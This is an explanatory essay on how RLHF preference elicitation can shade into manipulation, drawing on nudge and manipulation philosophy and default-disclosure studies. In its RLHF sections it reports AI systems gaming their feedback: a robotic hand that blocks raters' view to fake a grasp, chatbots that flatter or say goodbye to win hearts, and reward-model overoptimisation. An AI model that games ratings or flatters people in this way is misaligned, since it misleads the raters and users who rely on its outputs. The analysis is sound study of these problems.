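# When asking people for their preferences becomes manipulation in AI training

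## How AI systems learn from what people report

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare or score the outputs, developers build a statistical model that predicts those judgments, and further training makes the system more likely to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a rule, such as helpfulness, which most people can recognise in an answer more easily than they can define.

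The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made RLHF famous. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook revised in September 2026, describes RLHF as now one of several stages in training language models, alongside training on worked examples and training on tasks with checkable answers. AI-generated judgments have replaced some of the human ones, but leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

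Here, a rater is anyone whose judgments of an AI system's outputs help train it, whether a paid contractor or an ordinary user. Elicitation means getting raters to state their preferences, and it includes the question, the screen it appears on, the instructions and any training raters receive. People's answers depend partly on how they are asked, which is why *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) treats raters' judgments as survey measurements rather than direct readings of stable preferences.

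### From a comparison to a trained system

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the standard method. The researchers started with GPT-3, a language model that could continue a text but often failed to do what a user asked. Contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the system's own answers to about 33,000 prompts, four to nine answers at a time. Each ranking produced between six and thirty-six pairwise comparisons, depending on the number of answers.

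The next step turns comparisons into numbers. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, standing for how much somebody wants it. Developers cannot look up a rater's reward function, so they estimate it with a reward model, which is usually a language model altered to output a single score instead of text. To do this they need an assumption about how wants turn into answers, and that assumption is the preference model. The usual one, though researchers have proposed others, says that the probability of preferring output A to output B is the logistic function of the difference in reward:

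P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two outputs. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. As r(A) rises further above r(B), the probability approaches 100% but never reaches it. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Rewards of 5 and 4 would give the same result, since only the difference matters.

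Fitting the reward model reverses this reasoning, inferring rewards from choices. If 73 of 100 raters pick A, the difference in reward that fits best is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. Software does this for thousands of pairs at once, adjusting the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

Now suppose the developer rewords the question and 80 of the 100 raters pick A. The fitted difference rises to about 1.4. The outputs are the same, and the raters may want what they wanted before, but the formula has no term for the wording, so the whole shift goes into the reward.

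In the last step, the system answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score when the system drifted far from its starting point, because heavy training against a reward model tends to produce answers that score well without being good. Raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

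### What raters want and what they report

A rater's answer is a reported preference, which is distinct from what the rater wants or values. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) expresses the usual model of feedback as y = f(H, x, ε), where the feedback y depends on the human H, the example x and random noise ε. The formula has no separate terms for wording, instructions or pay.

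Preference reports contain considerable noise. The OpenAI contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. At Meta, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, had three raters judge each of a set of chat responses and trained reward models on the results. Training barely improved the models' accuracy at predicting one randomly chosen rater's answers, which stayed at around 59 to 60% for the standard type of reward model. Accuracy rose from about 67% to 71% on the pairs where all three raters agreed. Some of what a single rater reports is evidently a mistake or a whim, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some raters have no settled preference to report.

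In much paid rating, developers also deliberately create a gap between what raters report and what they themselves want. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to infer what the person who wrote each prompt had intended, and to judge the answers by that. A contractor who dislikes poems about frogs but rates a good one highly is doing the job properly. So neither a report that departs from the rater's own taste nor the influence that produced it is necessarily bad.

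### Where designers shape the answer

Designers start by choosing whom to ask. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and screened them partly on how often their rankings matched the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. People who disagreed with the researchers were therefore less likely to contribute to the data. Some newer methods choose a rater for each comparison. A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes procedures that pick the question and the rater together to learn the most about the reward model from each answer.

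Developers can ask raters about different qualities. Nie and colleagues, for example, had raters rank responses by how engaging they were rather than how accurate or useful. The answer scale matters too. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale, which has a tie in the middle, with an eight-point scale, on which a rater who finds the two outputs equally good must still report a preference. Developers commonly reduce the answer to A or B before fitting the reward model.

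Order effects are the most familiar worry from survey research, but the evidence on the order of responses is fairly reassuring. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), raters favoured the second of two responses by about 5 percentage points, though stronger models may have written more of the second responses. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual study, tested for order effects more cleanly by repeating a tenth of its comparisons with the options swapped, and raters' choices were more than 90% consistent on average. These results don't cover the order of questions over a long session, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists, along with fatigue, among the things that can change answers.

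Instructions probably affect ratings more than order does. While collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A rater could therefore prefer a smooth but inaccurate answer under the first instructions and reject it under the second without any change in values. They also told raters to reward humility about uncertain matters, and suspected that this was partly why the finished system hedged on simple questions, such as what happens to a pumpkin hit by a cannonball.

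Developers also give raters aids for making judgments. On the OpenAI screen, raters scored each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it (does it give harmful advice? does it fail to follow the instruction?) before ranking any answers. Researchers answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. When Meta's raters had to spot responses that broke character, the interface highlighted the character's traits. Such aids can make a judgment better informed, but they also direct attention to the features that the designer considers important.

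Pay, the last item on the list, affects all the others. Casper and colleagues point out that paying raters per example gives them a reason to cut corners. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences they collected were influenced by the instructions, by who gave them, and by the fact that rating was a paid job. We know little about how large these influences are. Lambert still lists as open questions whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values, and whether months of repetitive rating change what they prefer.

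### Paid raters and users who click

Professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models, according to Lambert. A small contract with a data vendor might cost around $500,000 and run for six weeks, and the buyer and vendor agree on long written instructions beforehand. The raters know they are rating and usually see two or more outputs side by side.

Unlike raters, users who can give a response a thumbs up, a thumbs down or a heart are there to get something done or to chat. They see one response, have no guidelines, and usually do not react. On Meta's AI chatbot, about one message in a thousand receives a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues for using these signals anyway, because raters who follow a company's guidelines express priorities that the company chose, which may not be those of the people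 who use the product.

That is a fair complaint about paid rating, but users' clicks can also mislead. Nie and colleagues, who used both sources in a social chat system, found that users tended to give a thumbs-up to concrete answers but not to useful clarifying questions. Users also gave it at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common. A model fitted to those clicks would score a warm goodbye above a long answer, and a long answer above a sensible question. The team therefore kept paid raters' comparisons as the main reward and used predictions of user behaviour only to help select training examples.

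### Why training on reports rewards influence

An output can earn a higher rating by being closer to what the rater wants, or by changing only what the rater reports, for instance by hiding a flaw, sounding surer than the facts allow or flattering the rater. The learning algorithm receives only the score, so higher-scoring outputs become more frequent however they earned their scores. Neither the system nor anyone involved needs to intend to deceive. In this sense, a system "gains" from influencing raters. Casper and colleagues conclude that RLHF will actively encourage misleading behaviour wherever raters can mistake it for good work.

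Researchers trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, using ratings from people who saw the three-dimensional scene as flat images. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight to the object, which looked the same to them as reaching for it.

Han and colleagues found something similar with real users. They built a reward model that predicted how likely a response was to receive a heart, then trained three versions of a chatbot. The predicted hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, while the weights for helpfulness and safety stayed fixed. Each version then answered at least a million live prompts.

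| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. So the systems trained on hearts said goodbye more often. The version that gave hearts the most weight answered a string of gibberish messages with a farewell every time.

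The 28% increase amounts to only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The most visible change in the chatbot was a more cheerful tone, which many users may sincerely have liked, and the experiment cannot separate those users from the ones who sent a heart only to say goodbye. But the chatbot's helpfulness fell, as scored by a reward model trained on paid raters' comparisons, which shows that users' reports had begun to diverge from its usefulness.

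Using paid raters does not remove the problem, because the system is trained to score well on a prediction of their judgments. The twelfth version of Meta's social chat system beat its predecessor on 70.7% of user prompts according to the reward model, well above the usual 50 to 65%, but in a live trial the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues responded by treating very high scores as a warning and aiming for win rates below 65%. Like the penalty for drift, such limits weaken the pressure to exploit the gap between a rating and what it is meant to measure, but they do not close that gap.

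No design could keep raters' answers free of influence. If a developer gives no instructions, raters have to guess at the standard. Shuffling the order of outputs evens out the effect of order across the dataset, but each rater still reads one output first. Every answer from an AI system also has some tone and presents its points in some order, so a clear and well-argued answer influences the rater just as a flattering one does. If some influence is unavoidable, which kinds are objectionable, and does the same standard apply to a designer writing guidelines as to a system that has learned to win approval?

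## Tests of fair influence: transparency, reversibility and respect for reasoning

The debate over unavoidable influence took its present form in 2008, when the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein published *Nudge*. Their examples include school cafeterias, pension forms and organ donor registers. On a rating screen, too, one person arranges options for another, so the tests that grew out of the debate also apply to AI training, with some adjustment.

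### Nudges and the claim that influence is inevitable

Thaler and Sunstein use "choice architecture" to mean the way options are presented to people, including their order, their wording, and what happens if a person does nothing. A nudge is any feature of this arrangement that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing economic incentives. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, but banning cake is not. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, point out that this definition, taken literally, would also include a 10,000-volt shock, because a shock is not an economic incentive. They prefer a wider condition from the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, which also rules out making an option take appreciably more time or trouble, or bring appreciably more social disapproval.

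On a rating screen, the order of two outputs, a scale with no option for a tie and a highlighted list of traits all fit the definition of a nudge. Pay does not, because it is an incentive. Thaler and Sunstein recommended nudging people towards what those people would themselves judge to be good for them, a policy they called libertarian paternalism. Nudges on a rating screen usually have a different purpose. A developer who rewords a question, for example, wants cleaner data and is not trying to improve the rater's life. Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, finds nudges more worrying when they serve society and not the person, because the resulting choice then fits poorly with the person's other preferences. Contract raters have at least agreed to judge on other people's behalf, whereas someone who taps a thumbs-up in the middle of a chat has agreed to much less.

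Thaler and Sunstein's first defence of nudging is that a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. No design is neutral, so they call opposition to all nudging a "literal non-starter". The design of a rating task can't be neutral either.

Hansen and Jespersen accept the premise but reject the conclusion. They observe that everyone must die eventually, yet nobody takes that as permission to kill. The argument leaves out the difference between a setting that happens to affect people and one that someone arranges in order to affect them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) illustrates this with Jones, who is travelling to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he cannot help bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. Jones could not avoid bumping into people, but that does not excuse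 bumping his rival on purpose.

A designer cannot defend a particular wording by pointing out that some wording was necessary. The designer has to justify the direction in which it pushes people's answers, or find a way to avoid choosing a direction. Shuffling the outputs does this for their order, but instructions are harder because they need content. Hansen and Jespersen argue that once choice architects know that a feature of the setting affects people's choices, leaving it alone can be a way of neglecting those people. A developer who learns that a phrase in the guidelines shifts ratings, and keeps it because changing it would be a nuisance, is responsible for the shift from then on.

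### Whether the person could notice

As a safeguard, Thaler and Sunstein borrowed John Rawls's publicity principle, which says that a government should not adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. They argued that violating this principle risks embarrassment if the policy comes out, and that it is also wrong because it treats citizens as tools. But a government can satisfy the principle while keeping a policy secret, as long as it would be able and willing to defend it in public. Thaler and Sunstein seem to have found the principle too weak, since they rejected subliminal advertising even when the government announces it in advance, because people cannot monitor influence they cannot see.

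Bovens argues that the stronger requirement is token transparency, meaning openness about each particular use of a method. Suppose that a government wants to reduce obesity and splices subliminal pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme. It can announce that it uses such methods, just as it can announce that it rearranges cafeterias, so this general openness, which Bovens calls type transparency, does not distinguish the two policies. Only the cafeteria policy is token transparent. A diner who pays attention can see how the counter is laid out that day and work out why, but a viewer without special equipment cannot see the pictures and would not know if the next one were an advertisement for the president.

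Bovens requires only that a watchful person could identify the intention behind each nudge and alert others. This requirement protects minorities who never agreed to the policy. The cafeteria does not have to put up a sign explaining its nudges, because he thinks that nudges "work best in the dark", a claim that later experiments on disclosed nudges have tested.

Hansen and Jespersen set a somewhat stricter standard. They call a nudge transparent only if encountering it can reasonably be expected to show the person both the intention behind it and the means it uses. They combine this with psychology's distinction between automatic thinking, which is fast and effortless, and reflective thinking, which is slow and deliberate. In their view, every nudge acts on automatic thinking, but some do so to steer a deliberate choice, while others change behaviour without any choice.

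| | Steers a deliberate choice | Changes behaviour without a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | "Look right" painted on London streets | Relaxing music while passengers board a plane |
| Non-transparent | Clever wording of the risks of a medical treatment | Smaller plates in a cafeteria |

The same technique can be transparent in one case and not in another. Hansen and Jespersen class a printer that defaults to double-sided printing as transparent, because people are bound to notice the paper coming out. They class a default that registers people as organ donors as non-transparent, because few people have thought about what the default does. For raters, too, much depends on whether the effect is noticeable. A rater who wants to record a tie will notice at once that there is no button for it, but one whose guidelines praise humility may never connect them with a growing preference for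 hedged answers.

What the person could notice also matters. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, separate three facts about a cafeteria: the healthy food is at eye level, its position affects what people choose, and somebody put it there for that reason. A diner can know the first fact without knowing the others. De Marco and Douglas also find that writers use "transparent" to mean four different things: the nudger would be willing to disclose the facts, the nudger does disclose them, the person could easily discover them, or the person is aware of them.

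A developer's willingness to disclose its influence is not enough for raters, since it leaves them knowing nothing. Constant awareness is too much to demand of someone comparing hundreds of outputs. A sensible standard is that the rater either knows or could easily find out that the influence is at work and what it is for. Even this standard can require the developer to volunteer information. Unlike a diner who can see the whole cafeteria counter, a rater sees only one version of the instructions and, however attentive, cannot tell that another group received a different one.

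### Whether the person can resist, and take the answer back

The other standard defence of nudging is that people remain free to choose otherwise. Hansen and Jespersen find this inconsistent, because advocates recommend nudges for exactly the situations where people fail to act on their considered preferences, yet rely on people's ability to act on those preferences as the safeguard. The freedom to choose otherwise may therefore be of little use in practice.

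The bioethicist Yashar Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, counts an influence as a nudge only if the person can easily resist it if they don't want to go along. Under the conditions that De Marco and Douglas quote from him, the person must have the capacity to become aware of the pressure and to inhibit the tendency it triggers. They must also be free of any other influence or circumstance that would make it hard to use those capacities. Bovens, in *Why couldn't I be nudged to dislike a Big Mac?*, explains that Saghai calls similar influences that people cannot easily resist "prods".

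An influence can shift many people's answers and still be easy to resist, if most of those people had no wish to resist it. Whether it is a nudge or a prod therefore depends less on the size of its effect than on the circumstances. Replying to his critics, Saghai (2013) restated the test in terms of obstacles, so that people can easily resist an influence unless something in their situation undermines their ability to do so. Payment per comparison is plausibly such an obstacle for raters, because it encourages them to rush. The order of two outputs might barely affect a rater who has ten minutes to read them, but strongly sway the same rater when tired and limited to forty seconds.

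Transparency and resistibility need separate tests. Saghai's first condition makes awareness part of resistance, and many writers agree with him, but De Marco and Douglas argue that people can resist an influence they don't know about. In their example, the head of a company secretly has the cafeteria put expensive, unhealthy snacks at eye level. Jacob, an employee who has avoided such food for years for the sake of his athletic body, easily passes them over for something healthier, without knowing about the nudge or being in a position to find out. A rater who always checks the arithmetic first could resist a confident tone in the same way. An influence can also be transparent but hard to resist. Hansen and Jespersen mention the sentence "you are now breathing manually", which hides nothing but which readers find themselves obeying.

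Reversibility is harder to achieve in AI training because both the answer and the model trained on it have to be reversed. A diner who regrets choosing salad can choose cake the next day, and the salad has no further consequences. A rater can change a ranking until it is submitted. But once the developer has fitted a reward model to the ranking and used that model to train a system, correcting the stored ranking changes neither model unless the developer repeats both steps.

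Giving each rater a right to correct their answers would not solve this. The reworded question discussed earlier raised the number of raters choosing output A from 73 in 100 to 80. Seven people answered differently because of the wording, but none of them can tell that it changed their answer. If one did realise and switched back, the fitted difference in reward would fall from about 1.39 to 1.32, removing roughly a sixth of the shift. In a pool of thousands, one correction would have almost no effect. Only the developer can detect the pattern, by asking the question both ways, and undo it.

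Asking both ways also resembles a check that Bovens proposes for genuine preferences. If someone takes the healthy snack when the counter is arranged to favour it, but goes back to ice cream as soon as the arrangement changes, Bovens is reluctant to say that the person really prefers the healthy snack. But he allows that a nudge can produce a lasting taste for healthy food, and that preference passes the check even though a nudge produced it.

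### What makes an influence manipulative

People also object to influence that bypasses their judgment instead of appealing to it. This is usually called manipulation. Philosophers generally place it somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion, but they have not agreed on what it is.

One popular definition comes from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest example, if it worked as well as its reputation suggests. The definition also clearly separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both operate in the open.

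But Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, gives examples of open manipulation. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father repeatedly tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels. In another case, a man wants a promotion that might go to a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. He openly tries to make her relapse by drinking in front of her and describing the pleasures of drinking, and he succeeds. Klenk also makes an objection that does not depend on intuitions about examples. If manipulation has to stay hidden, then a target who notices the scheme by luck has not been manipulated, even though the schemer behaved no differently. This view would also shift policy towards teaching targets to be vigilant and away from restraining manipulators.

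These examples show that an influence can be plain to see and still manipulate, so openness with raters cannot be a complete defence against the charge of manipulation. They also count against Hansen and Jespersen's view that transparent nudges are not manipulative.

Other philosophers think of manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what is most relevant. Anne Barnhill adds that falling short is typically not in the target's interest. Shakespeare's Iago, who fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions, is the classic example. The standard for attention is especially useful for AI training because it explains how someone can manipulate without stating anything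 false. For example, a screen that highlights a spelling mistake but leaves an invented statistic unmarked draws the rater's attention away from the more serious fault.

Defining manipulation as trickery leaves out some cases, however. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone creates no false belief and hides no motive. Noggle has more recently tried to include such cases by arguing that pressure succeeds when it makes people act against their better judgment, which is also a kind of mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this argument will convince people.

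Nagging fits better with an account of manipulation as pressure that falls short of force. In 1986 Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who is not persuaded that a drug is the best course but takes it because the doctor has made clear that refusal would be upsetting. The patient could refuse but finds it awkward. A contractor who believes that disagreeing with the researchers will mean less work next month is in a similar position. But pure misdirection puts no pressure on anyone, and most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation among others.

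A more ambitious idea is that manipulation interferes with people's ability to respond to reasons. In Massimo Renzo's 2025 version, manipulators deliberately use people's reasoning against them, so that those people do something they have no good reason to do, or do the right thing for the wrong reason. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a case that fits this account well. A presidential candidate who doubts that God exists quotes Scripture at every rally to win religious voters. The voters are reasoning when they infer from his speeches that he is like them, but their conclusion is false.

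Gorin thinks that manipulation need not lead anyone into a mistake. In one of his examples, a candidate named Green cares only about global warming, which will not win her the election. She adopts whatever other policies poll best, argues for them persuasively, and wins. Even if those policies were right, and her voters had good reasons for their choice and acted on them, Gorin thinks she manipulated them. In another example, someone spends two months giving a friend honest and sensible advice, only so that the friend will believe an enormous lie, but has to leave the country before telling it. If Gorin is right about these cases, an account that requires the victim to reason badly is too narrow. Some readers will disagree about Green because they see her conduct as ordinary politics.

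Gorin's later account (2018) defines manipulation as a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Green's speeches tracked the polls instead, and would have changed if the polls had. The encyclopedia objects that such accounts leave unclear which sort of reason the influence has to track, since there are many, including moral reasons, self-interested ones and those a person happens to recognise. It is easier to say which sort counts in rating than in most of life, because raters are answering a set question, such as which output is more accurate, and the reasons that count are those that bear on it.

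Klenk starts from the manipulator's attitude to those reasons. On his definition, someone acts manipulatively if they try to get a person to do, think or feel something without caring whether their method reveals to that person any reasons for it. Janice's father used guilt and Green used good arguments. Either method might have shown the target a reason, but both manipulators chose their method because it worked. Klenk first called such influence "careless", then changed the word to "indifferent" in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), since many manipulators plan with great care.

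The definition handles cases that rival definitions cannot, but it is also very broad. Klenk accepts that parents who steer small children are manipulating them, and that Thaler and Sunstein's choice architects are manipulators too. He can accept this because he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition. A job applicant who wears a suit to an interview is a harder case. The applicant wears the suit for its effect, and one day's clothes are little evidence of what somebody is like at work, yet hardly anyone would call this manipulation. Klenk acknowledges that his criterion could also apply too broadly to generative AI systems.

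Klenk's account of manipulation bears on systems trained on ratings. Klenk's example is YouTube, which selects recommendations for their effect on viewing and not because they show the viewer a reason to watch. Training on ratings is similar, since only the score counts. But a developer can tell raters to reward claims supported by evidence and mark down bluster. The score then depends partly on whether an output gave reasons, and the system is to that extent less indifferent to them. Klenk holds that an action either is manipulative or isn't, but for trained systems manipulation seems to be a matter of degree.

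### Nudges that give reasons, and doing without a definition

Neil Levy argued in 2019 that nudges can respect reasoning even though they work through automatic thinking. In his view, nudges make considerations salient and dispose people to respond to them according to their real weight, and the automatic processes involved are themselves mechanisms of reasoning. The OpenAI screen that asked whether an output gave harmful advice supports his view, because it worked by directing attention to something that mattered.

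Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, is sympathetic to Levy's account but finds it incomplete. A tobacco advertisement can draw attention to the fact that some attractive people smoke, which is no reason to buy cigarettes. Levy answers that the mechanism misfires in such cases. Parmer replies that we would need to know much more about how these mechanisms work to tell a misfire from normal operation.

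Parmer instead looks at the rules of thumb that nudges trigger. One such rule is to take the first option that is good enough, which may be why people pick the fruit near the cafeteria entrance. People can reason well with a rule like this if it suits the task and they stay ready to drop it when something better is available. On this account, nudging need not damage reasoning, but someone who knows which rules people use can still arrange a situation so that good reasoning leads them to the result that person wants. Gorin's honest friend with the undelivered lie did something similar.

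Given so many counterexamples, some philosophers have stopped looking for a definition. Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book that manipulation is a cluster of features with no sharp edge, including exploiting psychological weaknesses, lack of transparency and effects that the target does not want. Its core is the metaphor of operating a person like a machine, which fits better when more of the features are present. This view explains why nagging and misdirection can both count as manipulation while having so little in common. Cohen also concludes that manipulation is not typically bad, because so much of it eases ordinary social life, for example by calming someone's insecurities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that people who call something manipulative usually mean it as a criticism, and a neutral definition loses that meaning.

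Sophie Gibert went further in 2023, arguing that manipulation is never wrong as such and that wrongful cases are wrong because they infringe some other right. On her view, we don't need to define manipulation to judge whether an act is wrong, but she has to identify an independent right that was infringed in every wrongful case, including Janice's guilt trip.

Barnhill suggested in 2022 that, for many practical purposes, people need not agree on what manipulation is. They can identify the feature of an influence that prompted the accusation of manipulation and ask whether influence with that feature is a problem. On this approach, the rival accounts of manipulation are useful even if none succeeds as a definition. Hidden influence lacks transparency, and pressure makes an influence hard to resist. Trickery, failure to track reasons and indifference to reasons are all ways of influencing people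 through something other than considerations that bear on the question.

### Whether manipulation needs an intention

Most of these accounts describe a person who intends to influence someone else, which makes them difficult to apply to AI systems. The same difficulty affects the reply to the inevitability argument, since Jones was at fault because he bumped his rival on purpose. If a trained system has no purposes, its influence on raters may be no different from accidental jostling in a crowd.

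Even between people, manipulation can involve little intention. Marcia Baron holds that someone can manipulate by being reckless about how they get their way, as long as they want to get it. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who pay her too little attention, which makes them feel guilty. Plausibly, the gifts are manipulative even though Joan has no conscious plan.

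The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications on a digital platform and keeps whatever increases engagement. It could easily settle on features that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and deny that the algorithm manipulates anyone, but according to the encyclopedia, many people would probably dislike either option. Some instead speak of manipulation in a looser sense, and others blame designers who took too little care to prevent it.

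Klenk replaces intention with function. When a website makes a subscription hard to cancel, the design's function is to keep customers locked in, and that function explains the design whether or not any employee intended it. This closely fits training on ratings, because if flattering outputs become more common when raters score them highly, their effect on raters explains why the system produces them. Jostling in a crowd is different, because it happens whether or not anybody falls off the train. A system that has learned to flatter is therefore closer to Jones than to the other passengers, even if it intends nothing.

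This means its influence is not accidental, so we can ask whether that influence is fair. Blame is a separate question and seems to require somebody who could have known better, usually the developer.

### Three questions and a surgeon

The debate leaves three questions to put to any influence on a rater, and none of them mentions intent:

- Does the person know, or could they easily find out, that the influence is at work and why?
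- Can the person easily resist it, change the answer later, and have the change count?
- Does it work by showing the person considerations that bear on the question asked?

These tests can give different answers about the same case. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to accept an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die. A surgeon who believes the operation is the right choice mentions only the survival rate.

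Hansen and Jespersen class such framing as non-transparent. Bovens's watchful person might still notice it, since they could work out one figure from the other by subtraction and, if they had read about framing, guess the motive. But few people who have just received a diagnosis are likely to be so watchful. The choice is reversible only until the anaesthetic is given, and before then the patient can ask for time or withdraw consent.

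The third question is the hardest. The survival rate is true and highly relevant, so Levy could say that the surgeon has drawn the patient's attention to a good reason. But the death rate conveys the same fact. If the patient would have refused on hearing the death rate instead, the choice depended on the wording, which is not a reason for or against surgery.

Now suppose the surgeon adds, "I'm giving you the survival figure because people find it easier to agree that way." The influence is transparent, but the wording may still sway the patient. Giving both figures does better on all three questions, though one figure still has to come first.

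One of Gorin's cases does much worse on these tests. Dr Rasmussin's patient is ninety and insists on a treatment that he has already decided not to provide. To avoid upsetting her, he tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, and she "refuses". She doesn't know what he is doing, the wording sways her decision, and changing her mind would make no difference because the treatment was never on offer. Gorin also imagines a doctor who uses the same framing effect to help a severely depressed patient reach the decision she would endorse when well. He calls this manipulation but does not think it wrong. Failing one of the tests therefore counts against an influence but does not always make it wrong.

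The answers change again if the person is a rater. Two chatbot responses about the operation are identical, except that one gives the survival rate and the other the death rate, and most raters prefer the survival rate. They see both versions side by side, so they can spot the difference in wording much more easily than the patient could. They can also change their choice before submitting it. But the reward model learns to score the survival wording higher, and the trained system then gives that wording to patients who ask about the operation. Those patients see only one version and cannot change the ratings that produced it.

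## Telling people they are being influenced: care directives, AI training and chatbots

If designers can't avoid influencing people, they can at least tell them about it. Bovens expected that explaining nudges would make some of them less effective. A House of Lords committee had the same worry in 2011, and concluded that it was enough if a perceptive person could work out that there was a nudge. Experimenters have since tested the effect of telling people outright, starting with forms about end-of-life medical care.

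### Defaults that people know about

An advance directive is a form on which people record which treatments they would want if they became too ill to say. The form may have nothing ticked, or it may have one answer already ticked that takes effect unless the person changes it. In *Default Options in Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals for End-of-Life Care* (2013), Halpern and colleagues randomly gave 132 seriously ill patients one of three forms. When comfort-oriented care was already ticked, 77% of patients chose it, compared with 61% when nothing was ticked and 43% when life-extending care was ticked.

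According to The Decision Lab's *How defaults increased comfort-oriented end-of-life care by 16%*, these patients did know that they would get different forms at random, that every form offered the same options, and that they could change their decision at any point.

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested disclosure directly in *Warning: You are about to be nudged*. They asked Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers (average age about 50) to fill in a hypothetical directive online. The article gives 758 participants in one place and 1,027 in another. Hagmann (2014), a co-author, listed 543 alumni and 216 readers in a talk on the study, which supports the smaller figure.

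Participants first chose an overall goal for their care, then accepted or declined each of five treatments, such as dialysis and a feeding tube, or left the decision to someone else. Half had forms with the comfort answers already ticked, and the other half had the life-prolonging answers ticked. Some participants learned about the defaults before starting and others only after finishing. Everyone then answered the same questions again on a form with nothing ticked. The table shows the average answers for the five treatments.

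| What participants knew when answering | Default on the first form | Comfort | Someone else decides | Prolong life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not told yet | Comfort | 46.9% | 28.8% | 24.2% |
| Not told yet | Prolong life | 30.2% | 28.2% | 41.6% |
| Told before the first form | Comfort | 50.7% | 22.4% | 26.9% |
| Told before the first form | Prolong life | 41.2% | 20.9% | 37.9% |
| Told after the first form, answering again on a blank one | Comfort | 47.3% | 30.4% | 22.3% |
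| Told after the first form, answering again on a blank one | Prolong life | 36.3% | 26.6% | 37.1% |

Without disclosure, the default changed how often people chose comfort by about 17 percentage points. Telling people beforehand reduced the difference to about 10 points, and telling them afterwards and letting them choose again reduced it to 11. Disclosure therefore removed between a third and a little under half of the effect. The evidence that the default still had an effect after an advance warning is fairly weak, since the effect was statistically significant only for dialysis and for the average across the five treatments.

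The distribution of answers changed little after a late disclosure. Among people who had started with the life-prolonging default, the share of comfort answers rose by 6 percentage points, so at least 6 in 100 people changed their answers. In the other group, no share moved by more than 2 points. More people may have switched, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in these totals.

The defaults had no detectable effect on the overall goal. More than 75% of participants chose comfort whichever form they had, which suggests that a pre-ticked box has little effect on people who already know what they want. Defaults did shift the overall goals of Halpern's patients, and Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that their own highly educated participants had firmer views. In *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, a study of Chinese patients with advanced cancer, 66% chose life-extending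 care when that option was already ticked, compared with 37% on a standard form without a default.

How far these results generalise depends on the wording of the disclosure. Participants learned what a default is, that the researchers had split them into two groups, and which answers each group would find ticked. The notice didn't tell them that ticked answers tend to influence people's choices, so of the three facts that De Marco and Douglas separate, it conveyed the arrangement but not its effect. A blunter warning might have worked better. But even someone who knows that defaults influence choices cannot tell how far one has moved their own answer, or how much to correct for it.

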